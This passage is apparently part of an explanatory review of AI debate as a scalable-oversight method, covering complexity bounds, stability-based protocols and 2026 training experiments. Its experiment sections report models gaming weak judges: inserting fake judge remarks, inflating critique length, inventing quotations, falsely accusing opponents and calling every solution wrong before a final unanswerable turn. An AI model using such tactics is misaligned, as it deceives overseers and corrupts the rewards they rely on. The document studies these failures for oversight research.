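Refuting a bad plan is much easier, because Bob only has to check the one Alice proposed. So the honest side can be efficient in both roles even when solutions are hard to find.

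### Reading a few bits of a very long trace

The judge's reading takes much less work than the sampling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026 a bound of log₂(s) + 3 bits on what the judge reads for a circuit of s gates, which is about 43 bits for a trillion gates. Alice has to write down a trillion gate values, which fill 125 gigabytes.

Their model assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they list debaters with limited computation as an open problem. But the proof of this bound doesn't require unlimited power. Alice evaluates the circuit, and Bob evaluates it again and looks for a difference. Both can do this in roughly s steps.

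Their broader result for PSPACE does rely on powerful debaters. Alice and Bob first hold a full debate, which may take exponential computation to play well. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would have made to decide the winner, and Bob points to a mistake in it, so the judge reads only a few bits of the calculation.

It would be hard to prove that any efficiently solvable problem requires the judge to read much more than this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if some problem in P required the judge to read log₂(n) + 6 bits, any circuit solving it would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n gates, so proving that a problem in P requires that much reading would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

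The 43 bits can't be compared with 43 human judgements, because each gate performs a simple logical operation and the model contains no human-judgement oracle. In the caffeine review, a few bits are enough to identify the disputed study, but the judge may need thousands of opinions to decide whether Alice's probability is right.

The length of the trace is harder to reduce than the number of opinions. Better constants or clearer questions can mean fewer opinions, but Alice still has to write out all T steps, and Bob has to check them.

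### Proofs that a program can check

If a program can check every step, neither the oracle nor human raters are needed. Some systems that extend blockchains already settle disputes this way. They treat a computation as valid unless someone challenges it. In *Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean*, Ceresa and Sánchez describe how, after a challenge, two opposing players produce a small proof of the error, which the blockchain can check with little computation.

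A formal proof makes even the opponent unnecessary. Bob is useful when the judge has little time, but a program can usually read the whole argument. Alice writes hers in a language such as Lean, and the checker verifies it from beginning to end. The proof is both the witness and the full trace.

AI systems now produce such proofs for research mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that solve long-standing open problems or make substantial progress on them. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of its Astra model found the solutions, using computation that would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. People then used Astra to prepare the manuscripts, after which the model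 translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that Lean users write in place of a missing proof.

Mathematicians can accept these proofs without trusting Astra, but they do have to trust the checker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that all work of this kind depends on the formal tools being reliable. Someone also has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because Lean only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written. When a result has a manuscript but no formal proof, readers have to look for errors in the usual way.

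Formal proof wouldn't settle the caffeine question. Lean could verify the statistical calculations, but no checker can determine whether a study's methods are clearly flawed until people turn that judgement into an exact rule.

### Traces that are too long to write

For questions that do need human judgement, someone has to be able to write a trace that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 paper from the team that wrote it, considers whether such a trace always exists. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations. Computer scientists widely assume that one kind of computer can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown, so in principle people could follow any AI computation if it were broken into steps they can judge. But a polynomial slowdown can be enormous. If the number of steps grows with the cube, 10,000 steps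 for the AI system become a trillion for people. This is especially serious when a system relies on patterns learned from a huge body of data.

The post explores a way around this. Alice writes a short trace that includes judgements only an AI system can make, and she expands a judgement into steps small enough for a human to check only when Bob disputes it. Suppose there are 10,000 judgements and each expands into 10,000 steps. The full trace would have 100 million steps, but this debate needs only about 20,000 if Bob disputes one judgement.

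The shortcut fails because it makes obfuscated arguments possible again. If neither debater can settle the judgements in Alice's short trace, Bob has to expand them all, and the shortcut no longer saves any work. The original protocol avoids this problem because Bob can check every step himself.

One proposed repair lets Bob test whether Alice can solve questions of the kind she relies on. He makes up a similar question whose answer he knows. In the RSA debate, for example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask Alice which interval contains the smaller one. If she can't tell, she has no good reason to claim to know where the factors of RSA-2048 are not. The post describes cases where this works and others where it fails.

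### How accurate and honest the debaters must be

Even with a short trace, an honest debater has to predict human answers very accurately. In the published protocol with K = 1, the proof relies on Alice's estimates being within 1/(8d) of the true probability, about one-twelfth of a percentage point, at every step. If a single estimate is off by much more than the judge's tolerance, Bob can stop the debate there and probably win, even if Alice's conclusion is correct. For a procedure of 1,000 steps, each honest debater in the proof draws about 50 million simulated answers per step. A model that outputs probabilities directly could skip the simulation but would need the same accuracy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much ability in AI systems, and ask whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

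Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. The theorems on doubly-efficient debate don't require equal capability. The dishonest side may be far stronger, as long as the honest side can run the procedure and predict the human answers. The theorems do require one side to be truthful, because if Alice writes a false trace and Bob says nothing, the judge accepts it. During training, Bob loses reward when he lets an error pass. Once the system is in use and people no longer judge the debates, his silence can let a false answer through unnoticed. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) adds that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any of the models.

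Removing Bob works only for some computations. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can efficiently verify every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, a judge without Bob has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore develop single-prover protocols for narrower classes, including computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong.

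Debate also needs a judge whose answers are right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the formal work on debate treats human judgements as correct by definition. The protocol for uncertain judgement allows for raters who disagree, but if three-quarters of them call a sound study flawed, an honest Alice must report 75 per cent and will probably leave the study out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats such shared errors as a weak point of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some queries wrongly.

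## Accepting only arguments that survive a few wrong steps

The trace protocol works only if an honest Bob can check every step himself. When an argument is too large for that, he can still check a sample of it, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that a few errors in its subclaims could not overturn its conclusion. Li and colleagues make stability a rule of the debate, so Alice loses at once if her argument is not stable.

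Their example is an AI system that has finished a social science research project and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees beforehand that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. Alice says whether each one is favourable, meaning both correct and supportive, and she needs at least 50 favourable papers.

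Suppose she says that 66 are favourable. If there is really no majority, at most 49 are, so at least 17 of her 66 favourable reports are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26 per cent chance of finding a false report. If he checks ten, he has at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one or more.

If Alice says that exactly 50 papers are favourable, a single false report would make her conclusion wrong. Bob has only a 2 per cent chance of finding it by checking one of the 50 at random, and he can't rule out an error without checking them all. The assumption may be justified in either case, but under a strict stability requirement Alice can defend it only with the wider majority.

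### Measuring how easily a conclusion flips

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability by adding random errors to the correct answers to the subclaims, so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be correlated in any way. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

When a conclusion is decided by the majority of 66 papers, ρ is about 4, so an error rate of 1 per cent per paper makes the conclusion wrong at most 4 per cent of the time. An argument with 60 necessary steps has a ρ of 60, and the same error rate per step can make its conclusion wrong up to 60 per cent of the time.

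This ρ is the same number as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask to compute something. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. In the example, any 17 of the 66 favourable papers form a sensitive block. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that can be spread over the sensitive blocks without any subclaim carrying more than 1:

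ρ = max Σ_B w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i sum to at most 1.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

ρ = min Σ_i t_i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B sum to at least 1.

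For the majority of 66, set t_i to 1/17 for each favourable paper and to 0 for the rest. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 favourable papers, so its weight is at least 1. The total over all papers is 66/17, or about 3.88. No smaller total is possible, because spreading equal weight over all the blocks of 17 gives the same value in the original program. Li and colleagues work with fractions instead of whole papers and get exactly 4.

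A conjunction holds only if all n of its subclaims hold, so each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Each subclaim therefore needs a weight of 1, which gives ρ = n.

The table gives ρ for different claims about 99 subclaims. The last column gives ρ⁵, which determines the resources needed for a debate with five such splits in a row.

| Alice's claim | Fewest false answers that overturn it | ρ | ρ⁵ |
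|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 hold, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 80 hold, and a majority is enough | 31 | 2.58 | 114 |
| 66 hold, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.88 | 882 |
| 55 hold, and a majority is enough | 6 | 9.17 | 65,000 |
| 50 hold, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 312.5 million |
| 99 of 99 hold, and all are necessary | 1 | 99 | 9.5 billion |

ρ also depends on which side of a question Alice takes. If she says that a conjunction is false because subclaim 7 is false, the only way to overturn her conclusion is to show that subclaim 7 is true. Every sensitive block then contains subclaim 7, so ρ = 1 and her argument is as stable as possible. If she instead says that the conjunction is true, she is claiming that no counterexample exists, and ρ takes its worst possible value.

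### Sampling where an error would matter

Li and colleagues' protocol uses the dual weights to tell Bob where to look. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a combining rule, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for ρ. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and each round then runs as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one yes or no. If the combining rule applied to these answers doesn't give the answer she has already committed to, she loses.
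2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the result is above the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After d rounds the judge decides a single leaf, and Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is wrong. Her answers to the subclaims lead to that wrong answer, while the correct answers would lead to the right one, so some of hers must be false. Reversing only the false ones would change the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. The dual program gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, Alice has to defend that wrong answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, she is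 defending a false leaf, or has already lost, with probability at least ρ^−d.

To solve the dual program, Bob needs only Alice's answers and an understanding of how they combine. He doesn't have to work out which answers are false, so an obfuscated argument gives Alice no special advantage.

An honest Alice wins every debate if she can find a decomposition that stays under the limit at every split and can correctly answer every subclaim in it. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for her, meaning it does best whatever Bob does. If her answer is wrong, Bob's sampling has a fixed minimum chance of exposing it, whatever she does. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average.

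With 99 subclaims per split, five rounds and ρ = 4, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates on the same question catch it with 99 per cent probability, and the judge checks one leaf in each. The whole tree has 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion. If every split is a conjunction, ρ is 99 and the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate falls to 1 in 9.5 billion, so sampling saves no work over checking every leaf.

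Limiting ρ alone is not enough to keep out obfuscated arguments. In Barnes and Christiano's logical construction, Alice splits each statement into two assertions that must both hold, so ρ is only 2, lower than for the majority of 66. But after 20 levels of splits, the tree has about a million leaves, and the chance of catching her is about one in a million. The rules therefore have to keep ρ^d small by limiting the depth d as well.

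An argument can still include some conjunctions, because the proof multiplies together one factor of ρ per level. Suppose a majority of 66 papers supports the conclusion, and each paper is sound only if it meets ten separate conditions. The combined factor is 3.88 × 10, or about 39, in a tree with 990 leaves.

Bob's calculation can also become difficult. For a majority vote, symmetry gives the weights immediately, but in general the dual program has a constraint for every sensitive block, and q subclaims can form up to 2^q − 1 blocks. An irregular combining rule over 99 subclaims could produce far too many sensitive blocks to list, so the rule has to be simple as well as stable.

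The more serious difficulty is noise. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice never gives a wrong answer and that the judge never misjudges a leaf. If either of them is wrong about 1 per cent of leaves, an honest Alice loses whenever Bob samples one of those leaves, which happens in about 47 of 4,700 debates. She loses these debates even though stability means the conclusion would survive a few scattered errors. A liar who plays as well as the theorem allows loses about 52, and chance variation can easily hide a difference that small.

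### What any better protocol would need

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. They treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker that can see Alice's entire tree, exchange any messages with her, and choose each question to the human-judgement oracle based on the earlier answers.

Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker asks at most m questions. For any such checker, a second set of human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m × ρ^−d. To be right at least 90 per cent of the time on both sets of answers, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about 820 questions. If all the splits are 99-way conjunctions and d is still 5, it is about 7.6 billion.

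The proof uses the linear program in the other direction. No matter how the checker spreads its questions over the subclaims of a split, some sensitive block receives at most a 1/ρ share of them. For example, in a 99-way conjunction, at least one subclaim receives no more than 1/99 of the questions. An error placed there changes the conclusion and will probably go unnoticed. Choosing such a block at every level leaves at most a ρ^−d share of the questions on the errors that matter.

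This limit counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it also holds for the trace protocol, where the judge asks at most one question even when every step is necessary. Bob must work through the whole computation before he can point to the wrong step. The protocol therefore saves human effort but not computation.

The proof assumes that every leaf contains a different question. If 99 leaves contained the same question, one answer would settle them all. The proof also applies to only one particular tree. The same claim may have a better tree, just as a primality test is better for showing that a number is prime than ruling out factors interval by interval.

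To improve on ρ^d for the same tree, a protocol would have to use something about human judgement besides people's answers to individual questions. The single-prover theorem for PSPACE does this for ordinary programs by working with their code. Li and colleagues think doing the same for human judgement is implausible, because it would essentially mean reading the code behind it. They leave open whether a milder assumption would help, such as some known regularity in how people answer. They also suggest that Bob might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, or use his own ability to solve the problems she can solve.

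### Prover-estimator debate

The same class of stable arguments first appeared in prover-estimator debate, where Bob only estimates probabilities. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim, and Bob estimates the probability of each piece. Alice gains if these new estimates imply that his old one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply it was wrong in the other direction. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with human judgement.

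Alice now has to locate an error in Bob's estimates, so Bob has the advantage when neither can find the flaw in her argument. Suppose one of her q subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is wrong by only 1/q and she gains little. If she hides the error in the same way again, his estimate is wrong by at most 1/q² in the next round.

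An honest Alice needs stability to protect her because it ensures that a large error about the conclusion requires a noticeable error about at least one subclaim. Without it, a dishonest Bob could deny her conclusion while misstating each probability only slightly, and no single estimate would be wrong enough to give her much reward. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so catching Bob late makes up for everything Alice lost earlier.

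Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. A dishonest Alice can expect at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin that Bob can reduce with more computation. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so some individual lies can succeed. It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

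Their proof constructs Bob's estimates with an algorithm that needs the true answers at each step, so nobody can run it on questions whose answers are unknown. The resulting strategy is small enough for Bob to use, but training has to find it. Li and colleagues' protocol gives Bob explicit instructions, which are to solve a linear program and pick at random. It can also handle the 99 papers in one split. In prover-estimator debate, that split would put a factor of 2²⁹⁷, a 90-digit number, in the bound on Bob's computation.

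An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Li, Xun and Chen found and corrected the error, and the current version limits the probability of error in each subclaim separately.

When the protocol appeared in 2025, a commenter praised the mathematics but objected that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. The reply was that it should for most people who knew about the problem, because they had seen it as a threat to soundness, and the new protocol shows that an honest Bob can counter a dishonest Alice. Only completeness remains in doubt, because an honest Alice may have no stable argument.

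The commenter answered that completeness had always been the problem. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same. On this view, the protocol doesn't solve the original examples.

The objection is right about those examples, since an honest argument that needs every one of its steps still loses. But the theory can be used to tell precisely which arguments lose, and how often an honest debater has a stable alternative is an empirical question. Even the physics debates of 2019 and 2020 don't settle it. The commenter thought the honest debaters there could plausibly have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

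### Spot checks without a second debater

If a conclusion survives a few errors, the judge may be able to check a sample of the argument without Bob's help, as in the single-prover protocols that Chen and colleagues propose. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Their simplest protocol for this case has three steps:

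1. Alice runs the computation, writes down every oracle question with its answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint prevents her from changing the record later.
2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the result she claims.
3. The judge chooses 2/ε entries at random, has Alice reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

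If more than a share ε of the answers are false, the chance that the judge misses all of them is at most 1/e², or about 14 per cent, and repeating the protocol lowers it. If fewer are false, the result is still correct. With ε at 5 per cent, the judge asks 40 questions, whether the record contains a thousand answers or a million.

The cryptography is secure only against a prover with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against unlimited computing power, but its number of questions grows with the number of stages at which new questions depend on earlier answers.

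Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness corresponds to a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, in which every answer gets the same weight. Using Bob's weights instead can be more efficient, but equal weights don't require Bob to be honest. In the example of the 99 papers, Bob samples only the 66 that Alice relies on, while a judge who treats all answers alike also spends time on the other 33.

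*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves the impossibility result that limits single-prover protocols. The result concerns computations that consult a random oracle, a black box that gives a random but permanent answer to each question. No succinct argument, meaning a proof that takes far less work to check than the computation takes to run, can cover all such computations. This holds even if the prover and the checker exchange messages, and even if the protocol only has to stop cheating provers with limited computing power.

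A random oracle's answers are independent of one another. Apart from robustness, one way around the impossibility is to assume that the answers are related. Chen and colleagues consider an oracle whose answers all come from a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree D can agree on at most D points. Alice therefore encodes all her questions and answers as polynomials, and the judge tests them at one random point from a very large range. If her encoded answers differ from what the oracle would give, they are almost certain to fail this test. One oracle question is then enough, even if every step of the argument is necessary.

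Human judgement is not known to have this kind of structure. A standard method can turn a database into a polynomial, but the judge must then be able to evaluate the polynomial at points that don't correspond to any real entry. For human judgement, someone would have to answer a question halfway between two meaningful ones. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

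Both of their methods also need an exact description of the computation before it starts, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build the tree during the debate. Chen and colleagues list three open problems: how to supervise tasks that people don't know how to do, which realistic tasks are robust, and whether the protocols would be efficient in practice.

### When every step has to hold

Stability excludes long arguments in which a single false step is fatal. The clearest case is a mathematical proof. A proof of 1,000 steps, presented as one split, has ρ = 1,000, and the judge gains nothing from sampling. Many plans have the same form. If a 50-step plan fails when any step fails, showing that 49 steps will work doesn't show that the plan will work.

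Safety arguments often depend on ruling out every way something could go wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a computer system can't leak data because each of 200 possible channels is closed. One open channel makes the claim false, so ρ is 200. If the judge could check a channel in a minute, checking them all would take less than a day and nobody would need a stable argument. But if each channel needs its own argument with 50 necessary steps, there are 10,000 leaves, and none can be skipped.

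Alice can defend the opposite claim by saying that the system is unsafe because channel 37 is open, and that split has ρ = 1. A debate under these rules can therefore confirm danger much more easily than safety. If Alice loses while claiming that a system is safe, she may simply have had no stable argument.

The restriction also excludes some true conclusions because they rest on too narrow a majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these losses, since their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. They add that it is reasonable to distrust an argument that combines many imprecise judgements and depends on every one of them. That reasoning is convincing for narrow majorities of disputed papers, but less so for a plan whose steps are each nearly certain.

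Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust if the judge rephrased questions, or asked several people and took the majority answer. This guards against people's occasional mistakes, but it doesn't make a conjunction stable. Suppose the judge puts each step of the 50-step plan to nine people. To hide a fatal flaw, Alice now has to misreport five answers instead of one, but she can put all five in the same step. The share she has to misreport falls from 2 per cent (one of 50 answers) to 1.1 per cent (five of 450), so ρ, by Li and colleagues' measure, rises from 50 to 90.

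Repeating the questions about each step doesn't solve this. If a conclusion needs 50 separate facts and each answer concerns only one of them, at least one fact accounts for no more than a fiftieth of the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn their suggestion about redundancy into a general theory. Any such theory would have to rely on redundancy in the evidence for the conclusion as a whole, not just on repeated questions about each step.

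An argument might have nine separate lines of evidence, each of which supports the whole conclusion and which the judge can check directly. If all nine hold and a majority is enough, ρ is 1.8. Even if each line needs ten steps of its own, the combined factor is 18, still much less than 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how this could work for a pull request. Alice supplies many tests of the program's behaviour. Bob may doubt that any one of them is sufficient, but together the tests can still make it likely that the code works.

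The tests show that the program probably behaves as intended, but unlike a step-by-step proof, they don't show that it contains no error. The lines of evidence must also be independent enough to justify the majority rule. If nine studies all use the same faulty data, Alice can report every one accurately and still reach a false conclusion. Sampling the studies wouldn't expose this, so the judge has to question the rule before the debate begins.

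For some claims, no separate evidence exists. A new theorem may have only one known proof, and a rare fault in a safety system may never appear in tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one group or the other. Many plans and safety arguments have features of both, because each step depends on human judgement and every step has to be right.

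## What experiments on checkable tasks show

The theorems describe what good strategies can achieve, but not whether language models will learn them. Several experiments published in 2026 measured what models do when researchers select or train them to win. Most used programming, logic or mathematics problems, because researchers can score those answers without relying on the judge.

The game is usually simpler than the ones in the theorems. Alice proposes a solution without splitting it into a tree of subclaims, Bob criticises it, Alice sometimes replies, and a weaker language model judges whether the solution is right. Researchers track Alice's accuracy, meaning the share of her solutions that are right, and how often the judge accepts them. If acceptance rises while accuracy falls, Alice is exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

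### Picking the most persuasive of many attempts

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-n selection to imitate training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for about $500. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated from each exchange the probability that the solution was right. The team calculated how accurate Alice would be if she submitted the best-scoring of n solutions and Bob chose the most damaging of m critiques. A larger n selects more strongly for solutions the judge scores highly.

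The main tests used 28 questions that Sonnet sometimes solved but usually got wrong. They came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (coloured-grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). Without Bob, selection made Alice's LiveCodeBench solutions more convincing but less accurate, though it raised her accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by about 20 points. Adding a critique reduced the exploitation on LiveCodeBench and miniF2F. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on miniF2F.

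The team gave Alice an equivalent amount of extra thinking to check that the gains didn't come just from producing more text. Debate still did better than extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but worse on miniF2F. Lean could have settled every miniF2F question by running the proof, but the judge saw only the text and had to guess whether it would pass.

Choosing Bob's most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to Alice's accuracy. This result matters because the case for debate relies on an opponent who tries hard to win. Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider it conclusive, because the estimates became noisier as selection got stronger and an ordinary critique often left little room for improvement.

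One published transcript shows that a critique can win with bad arithmetic. The problem is to find how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree, and Alice's formula is wrong. In one critique, Bob tested the formula on a centre point joined to two others, miscalculated the answer as 6, and concluded that the formula happened to match. The judge gave Alice a 59 per cent chance of being right. In a stronger critique, Bob used the same case but put the correct answer at 4, and the judge put her chance at zero. The correct answer is 5: one step out, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other point. The formula does fail in this case, but the judge accepted a wrong figure from Bob.

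On another programming problem, Bob objected that Alice's search method could miss the cheapest option, but even his best critiques didn't include an input on which her program failed. Selecting more strongly for winning critiques made Alice less accurate on this problem. This resembles an obfuscated argument, because her solution was wrong and Bob couldn't demonstrate the error. But the team had turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money, and Bob might have found a failing input with it on.

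The team varied the number of turns from one to three but always asked for critiques of one to three paragraphs, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of limiting the critiques' length.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) of Palaestra Research studied verdicts without selecting or training the debaters in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their debates, Bob may agree with Alice. The main baseline is consultancy, in which Alice defends her own answer and nobody criticises it. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In June they added about 740 competition mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

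The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions. On the grid puzzles, a judge who accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be correct 60.8 per cent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table gives the scores for each pairing, with the debater named first and the judge second.

| Task and models | Full debate | Critique without rebuttals | Consultancy | Answer alone |
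|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic: Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
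| Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic pairings, the first two in mathematics and the first in code. The gpt-oss result in mathematics is weaker evidence for debate, because the judge did just as well from the answer alone. Alice's defence of her own answers had made the judge do worse, and debate only brought it back to its answer-only level.

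Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps once the judge passes a capability threshold, which differs between subjects. A judge above the threshold checks Bob's objections, while one below it only summarises them. On code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. For debate to help, Bob must also be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers inferred these conditions from the same few pairings they are meant to explain, so the conditions still need to be tested on new models.

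Even a judge above the threshold may be following Bob more than checking him. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.875 when Bob was right and 0.466 when he was wrong. Following Bob works if he is usually right and has no reason to mislead. A commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is part of a "scaffolded grader", so the experiment doesn't test adversarial debate.

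Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the pairings where debate helped, but in the Arcadia experiment rebuttals improved accuracy in two of the three domains. A likely reason is that Bob wasn't allowed to concede in that experiment, so Alice often had a bad objection to answer. Elasky and colleagues didn't limit the form of the arguments in any condition.

### Training Alice and Bob together

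In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) went further and trained the debaters. They used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

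Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent when she trained without Bob and 74.7 per cent when she trained with him. Training on the answer key instead of the judge's votes gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. After the peak, Alice's accuracy held steady with Bob, but without him it fell even as the judge's reward kept rising. This difference matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because on questions without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

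When trained without Bob, Alice learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When trained with Bob, Alice didn't learn to insert these remarks, though she still took shortcuts.

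Bob also exploited the judge in preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, where he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, with similar results. This is the clearest measurement of a restriction in any of these experiments, but the limit applies only to critiques, and Alice's argument can be any length. The limit can also exclude a sound objection that takes 300 words to explain.

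The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. A rebuttal from Alice made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage. No rule required Bob's quotations to match Alice's text, although a simple program could have checked this.

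In another test, Alice worked without Bob and had to write her solution in short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary single-player runs and then fell faster. The format resembles a full trace, but the test doesn't show whether the trace protocol works, because that protocol needs Bob to point to a wrong step.

Knowing the truth wasn't enough for Bob to win either. When Kenton and colleagues trained him with the answer key, he learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well, but was slow to learn to persuade the judge of the right verdict. Theorems about debate avoid this problem by assuming that the judge decides the final step correctly.

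The comparison pools four debate runs, with different limits and prompts, against three runs without Bob. It also treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the statistical certainty. Brown-Cohen and Kenton aren't worried that Bob may lie, since users would receive only Alice's first answer and Bob is there to challenge it. This reasoning doesn't apply when people rely on the judge's verdict.

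### Better answers from a fooled judge

A smaller training experiment, reported in July 2026, found that Alice can improve even as the judge gets worse. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both debaters on the harder problems in the MATH set of competition questions, and Llama 3.1 8B judged them. Alice's accuracy rose in every run. With this weak judge, debate did better than training Alice alone on the judge's verdicts, but worse than training her on the answer key.

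Bob, meanwhile, learned to call every solution wrong. In the version with four turns, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. Bob would first say that a solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in the final turn, when Alice could no longer reply. With Qwen itself as judge, the same thing happened more slowly, and debate had no clear advantage over training Alice alone.

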